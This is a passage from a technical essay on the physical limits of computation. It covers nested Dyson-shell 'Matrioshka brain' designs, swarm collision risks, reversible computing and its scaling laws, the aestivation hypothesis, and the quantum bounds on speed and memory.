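His alternative has many nested shells. The innermost collects starlight, computes with it and gives off heat. A larger, cooler shell runs on that heat and passes its own heat outwards, and so on until the heat is too cool to be worth collecting. Each shell would use whatever material computes best at its temperature, which would also make good use of the mix of elements in a solar system. Most messages would travel inwards, where the paths are shorter.

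Bradbury placed superconducting computers among the outermost shells, at temperatures below that of liquid nitrogen, and said that their radiators would have to lie beyond the orbits of the outer planets. This is about right, since a complete shell around the Sun would be at 77 kelvin, the boiling point of nitrogen, at a radius of 26 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), which is between Uranus and Neptune. Little else in the design can be tested, and Bradbury described his paper on it as more a collection of notes than a formal presentation.

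He claimed that a Matrioshka brain would have between 1,000 and 10,000 trillion times the thinking capacity of all humanity. Computers no more energy-efficient than human brains would reach that range, if the builder had enough matter for them all. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts and a human brain uses about 20, so the Sun could power 1.9 × 10²⁵ brains. That is about 3,000 trillion times the six billion people alive in 1999.

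The reason for nesting is more doubtful. Bradbury thought that a single layer of computers might use about 30% of a star's energy, while nested layers could use 80–90%. This assumes that each shell uses up some of the energy and passes on the rest. But computers release all the energy they receive as heat, so every shell receives the star's full power. Only the temperature of the heat falls from one shell to the next, and the case for nesting depends on how much extra computing that fall allows.

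### A swarm at the Earth's distance

Sandberg's appendix includes a simpler, single-layer design called Uranos, a swarm orbiting a Sun-like star at 1 AU. Its parts range from solar collectors hundreds of kilometres wide to microscopic devices that travel between them making repairs. The swarm runs at 395 kelvin, the temperature a black surface reaches at this distance if it absorbs sunlight on one face and radiates from the other.

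Sandberg gave Uranos 3 × 10²⁵ watts to compute with. At 395 kelvin the Landauer limit is 3.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so it can erase

(3 × 10²⁵) / (3.8 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7.9 × 10⁴⁵ bits per second

He described the power as a 30% yield from sunlight, but it is only about 8%. A 30% yield would allow 3 × 10⁴⁶ erasures a second. He also wrote that Uranos could erase 10²² times as many bits as Zeus, but Zeus can erase 2.6 × 10³² a second, which makes the ratio 3 × 10¹³. Nearly all of this advantage comes from Uranos having more power, since each erasure takes about a hundred times as much energy at its temperature of 395 kelvin as at Zeus's 4 kelvin.

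Sandberg's node count is also too high here. He assumed that the swarm would use all the solar system's matter outside the Sun, except hydrogen and helium, with 1% of it set aside for collecting energy. If the rest became diamond nodes of the size used in Zeus, there would be about 2 × 10³³ of them, not 10³⁹. At one operation per picosecond each, they would perform 2 × 10⁴⁵ operations a second. The swarm could then erase about four bits per operation, so unlike Zeus it would not need reversible computing. But if the nodes are clusters with a trillion times the throughput, only one operation in about 2 × 10¹¹ could erase a bit.

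Cooling is easier than in Zeus. All this matter, spread evenly over a sphere with a radius of 1 AU, would form a layer 17 centimetres thick. Each square metre would receive about 1,360 watts, or 8,000 watts per cubic metre, a little over half the power density of a human brain. The heat would have to cross only those 17 centimetres to reach open space.

The drawback is communication delay. Two randomly chosen nodes are 660 light-seconds apart on average, so a message between them takes about 6.7 × 10¹⁴ ticks of the picosecond clock. If each tick counted as a millisecond of a neuron's time, an average message would take 21,000 years to arrive. A thought that needed the whole swarm could advance by one step every 11 minutes, or about 130 steps a day, compared with 16 a second for Zeus. Sandberg suggested dividing the work so that the shell would do the processing and Zeus-like bodies further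 out would store information. Bradbury noted that communication may matter more than computation in the human brain, and that for problems of that kind a cluster of cold planetoids with a much smaller power supply might do better than a full Matrioshka brain.

### The entropy budget

Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, worked out how much computing the second shell adds to the first in an ideal machine, a question neither Bradbury nor Sandberg had asked.

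Take a star with radius R*, surface temperature T* and luminosity L, which is its total power output. A shell of radius R surrounds it. The shell can't store a star's output for long without falling apart, so it must radiate as much as it receives:

L = 4πR²σT⁴

The star obeys the same law with its own radius and temperature. Dividing one equation by the other gives the temperature of the shell:

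T = T*√(R*/R)

For the Sun, with T* at 5,772 kelvin, a shell at 1 AU has a temperature of 394 kelvin.

Light also carries entropy. Radiation with power L from a black surface at temperature T carries away (4/3)L/T of entropy each second. The light arriving from the star therefore brings in (4/3)L/T*, and the light leaving the shell takes out (4/3)L/T. The shell is cooler than the star, so more entropy leaves than arrives. The difference is the most that the machine can create, and each erased bit creates at least k ln 2. Dividing one by the other gives the highest possible rate of erasure:

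r = (4/3)(L / kT ln 2)(1 − T/T*)

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that an engine running between two temperatures can turn into work. The factor of 4/3 is consistent with the Landauer limit because a warm surface emits part of its radiation in modes with a lower effective temperature than its own, and heat that leaves this way carries more entropy per joule. Wright's 2020 review omitted the factor, and his later paper corrected the omission. At 1 AU the formula gives 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ erasures a second, 16 times Sandberg's figure for Uranos.

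Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, reached nearly the same total, about 10⁴⁷ bit operations a second, for a structure at 290 kelvin. They left out the factor of 4/3 but assumed a cooler machine, and these differences nearly cancel. A complete shell at that temperature would have a radius of about 1.8 AU. They allowed a thousand bit operations for each calculation with decimal numbers, which gives a ceiling of 10⁴⁴ such calculations a second.

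Now add a second shell. The inner one, at temperature T₁, creates entropy in proportion to 1/T₁ − 1/T*. The outer one, at T₂, receives the same power as radiation at T₁, so its share is 1/T₂ − 1/T₁. In the sum the inner temperature cancels:

(1/T₁ − 1/T*) + (1/T₂ − 1/T₁) = 1/T₂ − 1/T*

The outer shell alone could have done this much work. The inner shell only moves some of the work closer to the star, and adding a third or a tenth shell wouldn't change the total either. The total depends on the temperatures of the star and the outermost surface.

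An ideal engine reaches Carnot efficiency only if it runs infinitely slowly. Wright therefore repeated the calculation using the endoreversible limit, 1 − √(T/T*), a common estimate of the efficiency of engines running at full power. With these engines, nesting makes the result worse. The table applies his formulas to the Sun.

| Arrangement | Erasures per second, ideal engines | Erasures per second, engines at full power |
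|---|---|---|
| One shell at 1 AU (394 K) | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁴⁷ |
| One shell at 4 AU (197 K) | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 2.2 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Shells at both distances | 2.6 × 10⁴⁷ | 1.8 × 10⁴⁷ |

With realistic engines, adding an inner shell reduces the total computing by 19%. An inner shell also doesn't help under Bradbury's assumption of a 30% yield. If every shell gets 30% of what a perfect engine would, the 0.3 multiplies each term of the sum and the inner temperature still cancels.

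### When nesting would pay

All this assumes computers that work at the Landauer limit. Scharf and Witkowski note that an average modern machine uses millions of times more energy per operation than that, and this energy does not fall in proportion to the temperature. For such a computer the useful quantity is work, and the same energy can do work repeatedly as it moves outward, because each shell turns it back into heat.

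A single shell can never extract more work than the star's luminosity, L. Wright calculated that five shells at 1,000, 300, 100, 30 and 10 kelvin could together extract 3.56 L, and an infinite number spanning the same range only 5.4 L. He accepted that this might justify a Matrioshka brain. However, the thermodynamic case for the design is strongest when the computers are inefficient, whereas Bradbury presented it as the optimal architecture for a civilisation with very advanced technology.

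The outer shells would also be hard to build. A shell at 10 kelvin would have a radius of about 1,500 AU. Spreading all the matter Sandberg counts as available over a sphere of that size would provide a quarter of a gram per square metre, equivalent to a diamond film 70 nanometres thick, and would leave nothing for the other four shells.

Two of Bradbury's other reasons for nesting hold up better. First, an element that is useless in a cold computer may be useful in a hot one, and Wright's formula doesn't account for which elements are available. Second, smaller shells have shorter signal delays. If ideal engines make the total amount of computation the same wherever the work happens, a builder could give urgent work to a small inner shell and slow work to the outer one. On a shell at 1,000 kelvin, with a radius of 0.155 AU, the average delay falls from 11 minutes to less than two. Whether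 this justifies the upkeep of an extra shell depends on how much of the thinking is urgent, which nobody has modelled.

Wright also idealised the optics. A warm shell radiates inwards as well as outwards, and the radiation sent back towards the star complicates the energy calculation. He assumed that every shell uses optical circulators, devices that send light along different paths depending on its direction of travel, so that a shell can take in light from below without returning any. Physicists have described schemes in which engines with circulators approach the ideal efficiency, and Wright took these as proof that the limit is physically possible. His conclusions hold roughly even without circulators, because the star would get only slightly hotter, changing the computing rate by a few per cent at most. A swarm with gaps would do better without them, because its members could also cool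 themselves by radiating inwards, past the star and out through the other side. Wright estimated a gain of more than 10% for a dense swarm and up to a factor of two for a sparse one.

### Small and hot, or large and cold

Moving a shell from 1 AU to 4 AU halves its temperature and roughly doubles the rate of computation, but requires 16 times the area. Far from the star, the rate grows as the square root of the radius, or the fourth root of the area. If mass is proportional to area, doubling the mass increases the rate by about 20%. Enlarging the shell until it cools to 10 kelvin would multiply the 1 AU rate by 42, but would require 2.4 million times the area.

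By the same calculation, a shell closer to the star does more computing per square metre. A shell at 1,000 kelvin has only 2.4% of the area of one at 1 AU but does 35% as much computing, nearly 15 times as much per square metre. A builder with too little material to surround the star should go closer still. Wright found that the best place for a single satellite is less than twice the star's radius from its centre, where the extra light more than makes up for the loss of efficiency. No known material would survive there, so in practice the melting point limits how close the satellite can be. He concluded that Dyson spheres are likely to be small and hot if acquiring mass takes any effort.

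His result for swarms differs slightly, because satellites on random orbits shade each other. If their total area is τ times the area of the sphere on which they orbit, they catch a share 1 − e^(−τ) of the starlight. For computing, the best swarm orbits at about 70% of the radius of a solid shell with the same area. That makes τ about 2, and 14% of the light escapes.

According to Wright, Brian Lacki, an astronomer with the Breakthrough Listen search for alien technology, argued in 2016 that Dyson spheres would be extremely cold so as to get the most work from their starlight. This argument is weak, because a shell at 300 kelvin can already extract 95% of the energy as work, and further cooling could add at most 5%. There is a better case for cooling a computer, since the energy needed to erase a bit keeps falling with the temperature. Scharf and Witkowski therefore reasoned that the last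 of a series of nested shells would be at nearly 3 kelvin, though they added that Wright's results call the motive for nesting into question.

Much of this disagreement is about how scarce matter is. A builder with only one solar system's worth of material and plenty of uses for it should build hot, while one with matter to spare and no hurry gains by going colder. Bradbury had a different reason for expecting Matrioshka brains to cool with age. He thought their owners would add outer layers for long-term storage, which needs a lot of mass and little power. Wright's formula counts erasures, so it is of very little use to someone building for storage.

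Starting with a smaller object would take less material. Scharf and Witkowski considered brown dwarfs, which are too light to burn hydrogen as stars do. A structure around one could have a radius of about 0.1 AU and need 1% of the material of a shell at 1 AU. They estimated that even a cool brown dwarf could support 10¹⁹ times the computing now done on Earth.

### Why a swarm and not a shell

The equations treat the machine as a continuous surface, but nobody who has studied the mechanics thinks it could be one. Dyson, replying to letters about his paper, called a solid shell or ring "mechanically impossible" and said he had meant a loose swarm of objects on independent orbits.

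One reason, Wright explains, is that gravity wouldn't hold the shell in place around the star. It is a standard result that a uniform hollow sphere exerts no net gravitational pull on anything inside it, so the star exerts no net pull on the sphere. A small push would set the shell drifting until it hit the star, unless it had engines to correct its course. Sunlight wouldn't hold the shell in place either, because light exerts no net push on a closed surface of any shape that traps all of it.

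A shell would probably collapse before it could drift. It isn't in orbit, so each part has weight, and the rest of the shell has to hold it up. For a thin shell with density ρ, in a place where the star's gravity is g, the compressive stress is

ρgR / 2

whatever the thickness. A diamond shell at 1 AU would be under about 1.6 terapascals, ten times the pressure at which Sandberg expected diamond to fail. Wright adds that such a shell would also be unstable to buckling, as a thin-walled can is when someone stands on it.

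Satellites avoid the weight problem by orbiting, but their orbits cross. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, worked out how long a swarm would last if nobody steered it. In a thick shell of satellites on random orbits, the average time before a satellite is hit is roughly

orbital period / (2π × share of the sky covered)

For a full swarm at 1 AU this is 0.16 years, or 58 days. Satellites there move at 30 kilometres a second, so a collision shatters both of them into fragments, each of which can destroy another satellite. Lacki simulated the growth of this debris with a simple model that treats the whole swarm as one well-mixed box. Because the early collisions multiply the number of projectiles, he estimates that the full cascade would grind the swarm down in about two days. *Dust to Dust*, a later paper on the same danger, agrees that a filled swarm left alone on random orbits would destroy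 itself at once.

Satellites in small, hot swarms would collide sooner. At 0.155 AU, the same formula gives three and a half days before a typical satellite is hit. For a full swarm around a dim red dwarf, at the distance where sunlight is as strong as on Earth, Lacki gives a cascade time of less than ten minutes (1.8 × 10⁻⁵ years).

Instead of random orbits, Lacki prefers to arrange the satellites in circular belts, with the satellites in each belt following one another. Two circular orbits of the same radius always cross, so every belt needs its own radius. The tilt of the belts should also change gradually from one to the next, so that neighbouring satellites move in nearly the same direction and any collisions are gentle. This arrangement leaves most of the space empty. Filling it with more belts would make satellites cross paths at high speed, so every satellite would need working engines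 and navigation to time its passage through gaps in the other belts. Even in a well-ordered swarm, the pull of planets or a companion star can make orbits cross within some millions of years, and uneven heating by sunlight also pushes satellites off course.

None of this rules out a maintained swarm, and a superintelligence living in one would have every reason to maintain it. But no central controller could steer a satellite out of the way of a piece of debris, because the satellite travels 20,000 kilometres in the 11 minutes that an average message takes to cross Uranos. Satellites would have to coordinate with their neighbours to avoid collisions, under rules that the whole swarm had adopted in advance. A mind of this kind could change its opinions slowly and by any procedure it liked, but it could never pause collision avoidance to settle a disagreement.

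### Computers in Earth orbit

Engineers have made a very small start on collecting the Sun's power in space. Wright estimated in 2023 that humanity had put about 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit. Lacki regards today's satellite constellations as swarms in their earliest stage, and they already use propellant to avoid collisions. Google's Suncatcher study and a SpaceX filing have since proposed putting data centres in orbit.

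The equations for Uranos apply to these machines too. A panel near the Earth receives 1,360 watts per square metre and, at an efficiency of 20%, turns about 270 of those watts into electricity. The chips turn all of that electricity into heat. One face of a radiator at 300 kelvin, shaded from the Sun and the Earth, radiates 460 watts per square metre. A one-megawatt station would need about 3,700 square metres of panels and 2,200 square metres of radiator, plus a way to carry the heat from the chips to the radiator.

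A signal takes 3.3 microseconds to cross a kilometre, during which a processor with a nanosecond clock completes about 3,300 steps. Satellites working on one tightly coupled calculation would therefore have to fly close together, which brings back the risk of collision. The one-megawatt station would intercept about one part in 10²⁰ of the Sun's light.

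## Reversible computers and machines that wait for a colder universe

A swarm around a star can compute more by collecting more power. The alternative is to spend less energy on each step, either by erasing fewer bits, as reversible computing aims to do, or by erasing them where it is colder, because the Landauer limit falls with temperature. Space will be far colder in the distant future, and a few writers have argued that a patient civilisation would put off most of its thinking until then.

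### Bennett's method

An ordinary program routinely discards information. If it adds 2 and 4 and keeps only the 6, nobody can run it backwards, because 1 and 5 would have given the same result. A reversible program also keeps one of the inputs. It turns the pair (2, 4) into (2, 6), and subtracting 2 from the 6 recovers the 4.

Over a long calculation these leftovers pile up. Rolf Landauer, who discovered the limit, concluded that a reversible computer would soon fill its memory with useless records. *On the performance and programming of reversible molecular computers* (Earley, 2021) describes how the physicist Charles Bennett solved the problem twelve years later. The machine first runs the program forwards and saves everything it would normally discard. It then copies the answer into blank memory, which erases nothing. Finally it runs the program backwards, which turns the saved records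 back into the original input and leaves only that input and the copied answer.

This takes about twice as many steps, and enough memory to record the whole calculation. Bennett later reduced the memory by splitting the calculation into segments, saving a few checkpoints and recomputing the rest when needed. Eight segments then take 27 segment runs instead of eight, with at most four checkpoints besides the starting state. Each doubling of the length triples the work and adds one checkpoint, so a calculation of about a million segments would take 3,300 times as much work as running each segment once, but only 21 checkpoints. More sophisticated versions need much less extra work.

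### What still costs energy

Uncomputing clears only what the machine computed itself. Observations of the outside world fill blank memory with bits that the machine cannot clear by running a program backwards, because it did not produce them. Saved answers use up blank memory too. A mind that keeps learning must therefore either keep adding memory or use energy to erase some of what it has stored.

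Errors also force a reversible computer to erase information. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli imagined a computer made of billiard balls on a frictionless table, which would calculate through collisions and need no power once the balls were moving. Bennett worked out that the shifting gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would randomise the balls' motion within a few hundred collisions. The machine could correct their paths, but each correction would erase information by replacing an unknown state with a known one.

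At any temperature above absolute zero, random thermal motion pushes a reversible machine backwards as well as forwards. The machine makes progress only if something makes forward steps slightly more likely than backward ones, and this uses energy. The builder can make the energy used per step as small as they like by accepting slower progress.

### How computing grows with size

The computer engineer Michael Frank found in the 1990s that this trade still favours large reversible machines over large ordinary ones. Hannah Earley's three *Engines of Parsimony* papers confirm his result, and the first proves that no machine, classical or quantum, can scale better under the same assumptions.

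Her simplest model is a Brownian computer, a crowd of molecule-sized processors jostled by heat. Each of the N parts attempts λ steps a second. It goes forwards with probability p and backwards with probability q, and the difference, b = p − q, is its bias. A part therefore makes λb steps of net progress a second. When b is small, the whole machine produces entropy at a rate of 2Nλb², in units of Boltzmann's constant. If it can get rid of P watts of heat at temperature T, then

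b = √(P / 2kTλN)

and the net rate of the whole machine is

Nλb = √(PλN / 2kT)

The heat P has to leave through the surface, so it grows with the area A, while the number of parts grows with the volume V. A reversible machine's total rate of operations therefore grows as √(AV), or R^2.5 for a sphere of radius R. An ordinary machine releases a fixed amount of heat per operation, so its rate grows only with A, or R². Making the radius 100 times larger multiplies the rate by 10,000 for an ordinary machine and by 100,000 for a reversible one.

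The advantage arises for the same reason as in Sandberg's quantum-dot logic, where each part's heat output falls with the square of its speed. Twice as many parts running at half the speed therefore do the same work with half the heat. Quanta Magazine (2025) adds that if reversible chips run slowly enough to need little cooling, a builder can also pack them closer together, which saves some of the time spent moving data.

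Earley assumes a fixed density of material and a maximum flow of power through each square metre of surface. The area that counts is that of the smallest convex surface around the machine. Fins and folds don't help, because their heat still has to cross that surface. She also assumes that each part works on its own. The law then changes with size:

| Size of machine | Total rate grows as | Reason |
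|---|---|---|
| Typically below a nanometre | V, or R³ | There is ample surface to remove the heat |
| Up to 2.7 AU, at the density of water | √(AV), or R^2.5 | Heat removal limits the bias |
| Beyond 2.7 AU | √(AR), or R^1.5 | A solid ball would collapse into a black hole, so the machine must be a shell |
| Around the size of the visible universe | R | The shell's mass limits its speed |

The 2.7 AU threshold is generous because it accounts for gravitational collapse but not the strength of materials. Sandberg's limit for a solid ball of diamond is about 40,000 times smaller. A loose swarm could be larger, but it would be far less dense.

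Errors inside the machine may end the advantage sooner still, so a large reversible computer has to be extremely reliable. Errors happen throughout the volume, but the entropy from correcting them has to leave through the surface. Earley considers a room-temperature machine with parts 10 nanometres across and a surface that can radiate 500 watts per square metre. If each part had one error a year, the machine could have a radius of up to about 16,000 kilometres and still shed the heat from its corrections. At one error a second, the maximum radius would be half a metre.

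### The cost of synchronising

For a mind, raw speed matters less than whether its parts can combine their results. The second *Engines of Parsimony* paper covers this, and its result is much less favourable to large machines.

Earley compares two communicating processors to wagons on crossing tracks. A barrier at the crossing opens only when both wagons are there. Each wagon rolls backwards almost as often as forwards, so the first to arrive will almost certainly roll away before the second arrives. The chance that a given wagon is at the crossing is proportional to b, and the chance that both are there is proportional to b². The processors therefore take independent steps at a rate of about λb, but synchronise at a rate of only about λb².

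The first wagon can't simply wait, because waiting is not reversible. If time ran backwards, nothing would determine how long the wagon should stay before setting off again. Earley tried giving each part a counter that records how long it has waited and then counts back down after the meeting. Her simulations at first seemed to show a smaller delay, but they measured how long the parts took to reach the meeting point, and the parts tended to drift back from there. Measured properly, the delay is still at least of order 1/b². It is longer if three or more parts must meet at once, though a series of meetings in pairs avoids the extra delay.

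The table uses her 10-nanometre parts, each attempting one step a second at room temperature, with the same cooling of 500 watts per square metre. It omits constant factors close to one.

| | Radius 100 m | Radius 10 km | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 4 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10³⁶ | 1,000,000 times more |
| Bias, b | 0.043 | 0.0043 | 10 times smaller |
| Time for one part to make a net step | 23 seconds | 4 minutes | 10 times longer |
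| Time for one part to synchronise | 9 minutes | 15 hours | 100 times longer |
| Net steps a second, whole machine | 1.8 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10³⁴ | 100,000 times more |
| Synchronisations a second, whole machine | 7.6 × 10²⁷ | 7.6 × 10³¹ | 10,000 times more |

The surface area also grows 10,000 times. This is no coincidence, because b² is proportional to A/V, and multiplying it by the number of parts gives

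V × (A/V) = A

So total synchronisation follows the same law as an ordinary, irreversible computer. Earley's explanation is that synchronising is a hidden form of erasure. Before two parts synchronise, each might be at any of many points in its calculation. Afterwards both are at a known point, and the surroundings have to absorb the lost uncertainty.

Faster parts would not help either. Substituting the formula for b gives a synchronisation rate per part of

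λb² = P / 2kTN

and λ has cancelled out. With the figures in the table, a part needs about 5.5 seconds to synchronise for every metre of the machine's radius. The wait imposed by heat is more than a billion times longer than the wait imposed by the speed of light, and the ratio is the same at every size. For a machine of this kind, the delay ratio badly understates how hard it is to act as one.

Zeus, Sandberg's planet-sized design, does rather better. Suppose its 5 × 10²⁸ nodes were reversible parts of Earley's kind, each attempting a trillion steps a second within the ten-gigawatt heat budget. Each node would make about 40 million net steps a second, roughly 1/25,000 of the rate Sandberg assumed, and could synchronise about 1,800 times a second. That is enough, because a planet-wide thought advances only 16 times a second. But if each node were a cluster of a trillion processors, each processor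 could synchronise only about once every 17 years. The planet could therefore hold a mind with relatively few parts, or one with vastly more parts that almost never synchronise.

### Ways round the penalty

Earley suggests two remedies. The first is to ration synchronisation. The machine reserves a large share of its power for communication and lets only a few parts communicate at a time. About √(AV) parts can then synchronise as fast as the others compute alone. In the 10-kilometre machine this is about one part in 230, and each would wait four minutes instead of 15 hours. The total rate of synchronisation still grows only with area, because fewer parts participate. Rationing would suit a hierarchy in which a small coordinating group communicates constantly and everything below it works alone for long periods.

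Her other proposal, which relies on the quantum Zeno effect, removes the need for synchronisation by using only one processor. Over short times, the chance that a disturbance has knocked a quantum system off course grows with the square of the time since the last check, so very frequent checks keep it on course with little overhead. In principle the machine could do all its computing as one sequence of steps and switch between tasks, as a single-processor computer does. Earley calls it impractical to measure large subsystems as a whole. Her scaling law also leaves out signal delay. Any step that needs data from the far side of a ball 10 kilometres in radius could have to wait 67 microseconds for it.

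Earley's thesis adds a third possibility and narrows the original claim by limiting the penalty to parts that evolve independently between interactions. Frank had imagined a lattice of clockwork units with bicycle chains joining neighbouring axles, so that no unit could drift far out of step with its neighbours. Earley conjectures that such coupling is necessary for efficient communication and could make the penalty arbitrarily small. It helps only with messages that the receiver expects, and receiving an unexpected message still requires an erasure.

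This is probably the best hope for a large reversible mind, but it is a conjecture supported by a thought experiment. It also suits a mind that runs on a timetable. Regular exchanges between neighbouring parts could use little energy, while sending an unexpected idea to every part would use a lot.

Without coupling, the machine is best at work that divides into nearly independent pieces, such as brute-force searches, simulations that average many random trials, and ray tracing. Strictly serial work, or work that needs constant synchronisation, is again limited by the area law. Earley suggests putting such work in a thin outer shell of faster hardware and running the searches in the interior.

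The third *Engines of Parsimony* paper finds a similar problem with shared memory. If every part had to fetch memory from a central store, the trip time would grow as 1/b³, so a trip in the 10-kilometre machine would take 1,000 times as long as in the 100-metre one. Spreading free memory throughout the machine avoids the trip. But taking or returning a unit changes the entropy of the pool, and a weakly driven part often lacks the energy to do this. Earley designed a molecular scheme that gathers the necessary energy from the surroundings, but it slows each exchange by about as much as a synchronisation does.

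### Reversible chips

Engineers have been building reversible processors since the 1990s. Frank and his colleagues made three between 1996 and 1999, ending with Pendulum, a 12-bit processor. Frank and Earley now work at Vaire Computing, which Earley co-founded. The most recent measured result comes from the company's test chip, Ice River.

Ice River recovers part of the energy that a normal chip would turn into heat. A resonator, a circuit in which energy swings back and forth, supplies the energy and takes some of it back between clock cycles. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at a data rate of 500 megahertz. A factor of 1 would mean no gain. If the factor is the energy a conventional circuit would use divided by the energy this one uses, the adder saves 29%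 and the capacitors 44%.

This fits Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, which reports that the chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Earlier figures were higher. *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy* (Clarke) reports that the company's simulations had predicted 50% before the first chip arrived, and *Startup working on 'reversible computing' chip for AI says initial tests show* (Kahn, May 2025) reported a 50% saving from initial tests. The adder is the better guide to a working computer because it performs a calculation.

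The theory allows much larger savings. The first *Engines of Parsimony* paper estimates that conventional computers use around 10⁸ times the Landauer limit for each bit they discard. A 30% saving reduces that to 7 × 10⁷. Slowing Ice River would reduce it further, but if energy per operation fell exactly in proportion to speed, the chip would have to run at about seven cycles a second to reach the limit. Leakage through its transistors would outweigh the savings well before the chip got that slow.

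Ice River shows that a reversible circuit can save energy overall at a useful speed, but it provides almost no evidence about machines that compute far below the Landauer limit. In 2026, Peddie's *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips* described the company's silicon as a proof of concept rather than a commercial product. Vaire's website lists articles from 2026, but none of their titles mentions a newer chip. Nobody has built a machine large enough to test Earley's scaling laws.

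### Thinking more slowly for ever

A civilisation that can't avoid erasing bits could use less energy to erase each one by waiting for the universe to cool. Freeman Dyson worked out in *Time Without End* (1979) how a finite store of energy might support an infinite amount of thought.

He assumed that living things could rebuild themselves to work at any temperature, and that they would think at a speed proportional to that temperature. Each thought would still produce the same amount of entropy, so the energy it used would also be proportional to temperature. A creature at half the temperature would think half as fast and use a quarter of the power.

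The trouble is getting rid of the heat. Dyson calculated that the most a given body can radiate falls as T³, while the heat it produces falls only as T². Below some temperature, a creature that thought continuously would overheat. His solution was hibernation. The creature would radiate all the time but think for a share of the time proportional to T, which makes its average rate of thought proportional to T² and its average power to T³. If it lets its temperature fall with time as t^(−α), then

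total thought ∝ ∫ t^(−2α) dt

total energy ∝ ∫ t^(−3α) dt

For any α between 1/3 and 1/2, the first integral grows without limit while the second stays finite. With α = 0.4, a population of ten billion, each using 200 watts when the universe is its present age, would use about 4 × 10³⁰ joules over the rest of time. The Sun gives off that much energy in roughly three hours.

In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000), argued that this ruins the scheme. If the acceleration continues, every observer ends up surrounded by a horizon, beyond which nothing can ever reach them. The horizon itself gives off faint radiation, at a temperature of

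T = ħH / 2πk ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁰ K

where H is the final expansion rate and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Nothing can cool below that without using energy to do so. The cost of a thought therefore stops falling, and since only a finite amount of energy lies within reach, the number of thoughts is finite too. Krauss and Starkman also doubted that hibernation would work even without acceleration, because the alarm clock would need energy and because a finite quantum system has only discrete energy levels to fall through. Dyson replied that this was fatal to digital life but not to analogue life, which stores information in continuous quantities, as long as the expansion was not accelerating. On the evidence for acceleration, Krauss and Starkman win the argument about eternity.

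### Sleeping until the universe is cold

The background radiation is now at about 3 kelvin and will take a little over a trillion years to cool to the floor of 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. By the Landauer limit, a joule used then would erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule used now. *That Is Not Dead Which Can Eternal Lie* (2017), by Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Milan Ćirković, uses this to propose the aestivation hypothesis, named after the sleep of some animals through a hot season. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would gather its resources early and then sleep until the universe was colder. This would also explain why astronomers see no sign of alien civilisations.

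Charles Bennett, who had shown how to uncompute, wrote a rebuttal in 2019 with the economist Robin Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel. Their *Comment on "The Aestivation Hypothesis for Resolving Fermi's Paradox"* objects that a computer doesn't have to send its entropy into the background radiation. The universe today is full of matter far from its maximum entropy. A computer can move its unwanted randomness into that matter, adding one bit of disorder for each bit erased, whatever the temperature of the background radiation.

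A gas that fills only half of its box shows why. As the gas expands slowly into the other half, each molecule takes up one bit of entropy and does kT ln 2 of work, which is exactly the Landauer limit. The work equals the limit at any temperature, so each molecule provides enough work for one erasure whether the box is at 300 kelvin or 3. The builder uses up some of the order in the gas but no stored fuel.

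The rebuttal succeeds because Sandberg and his colleagues' argument for sleeping depends on each erasure today preventing 10³⁰ erasures in the far future. With a reservoir of this kind, each erasure today prevents only one later erasure, so the civilisation has no reason to sleep. Many of these reservoirs will also run down unused as stars burn out and gas disperses.

The original arithmetic does hold for stored fuel that a civilisation burns to radiate heat into space. Letting a kilogram of hydrogen atoms double in volume allows about 6 × 10²⁶ erasures, while fusing the same kilogram and radiating the energy into today's sky allows about 2 × 10³⁷. A civilisation with large ambitions might therefore save most of its fuel but keep computing now by using the order it finds around it, so it would have no reason to go dormant.

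Even for stored fuel, a gain of 10³⁰ is out of reach. At 2 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, the typical wavelength of heat radiation is more than 100 billion light years, longer than the distance to the horizon, and a body much smaller than the wavelength radiates very poorly. A sphere with a radius of 1 AU could radiate well only down to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ kelvin, where the wavelength is also about 1 AU. At that temperature, each joule could still erase 10¹⁴ times as many bits as it can today, but the whole sphere would radiate only 2 × 10⁻³⁹ watts, the heat produced by erasing one bit every minute and a half.

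## Ultra-dense matter and black holes as computers

Cold, slow machines save energy on each step. A machine designed for speed would instead pack so much energy into a small space that every particle changes state as fast as quantum mechanics allows. The theoretical speeds are enormous, and the densest possible machine of this kind is a black hole, an object so compact that light cannot escape from it.

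### Limits on speed and memory

To compute, some part of a machine has to move from one state to another that a measurement could reliably tell apart from the first. Norman Margolus, who worked on CAM-8, and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs at least

t = πħ / 2E

to do this. A machine with total energy E can therefore make at most 2E/πħ such changes a second, or half as many if its parts have to pass through a long sequence of different states. Dividing the machine up makes no difference, since a million logic gates that share the energy equally each run at a millionth of the speed.

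Some earlier arguments for limits of this kind misread Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, and Rolf Landauer, quoted by Sandberg, objected to people publishing limits that anyone could work out on a napkin. The Margolus–Levitin limit, by contrast, is a theorem, and some hardware already reaches it. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, Seth Lloyd points out that a nuclear spin in a magnetic field flips as fast as the energy of its interaction with the field permits. It is slow only because that energy is a tiny fraction of the nucleus's mass-energy.

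The physicist Jacob Bekenstein found a limit on memory. Quantum uncertainty blurs together states that are too similar, so a region of radius R containing energy E has a finite number of distinguishable states, and

bits ≤ 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

The Bekenstein bound limits the information in an object at rest to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits multiplied by its mass in kilograms and its radius in metres. Sandberg calculates that a proton could hold 44 bits.

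### The ultimate laptop

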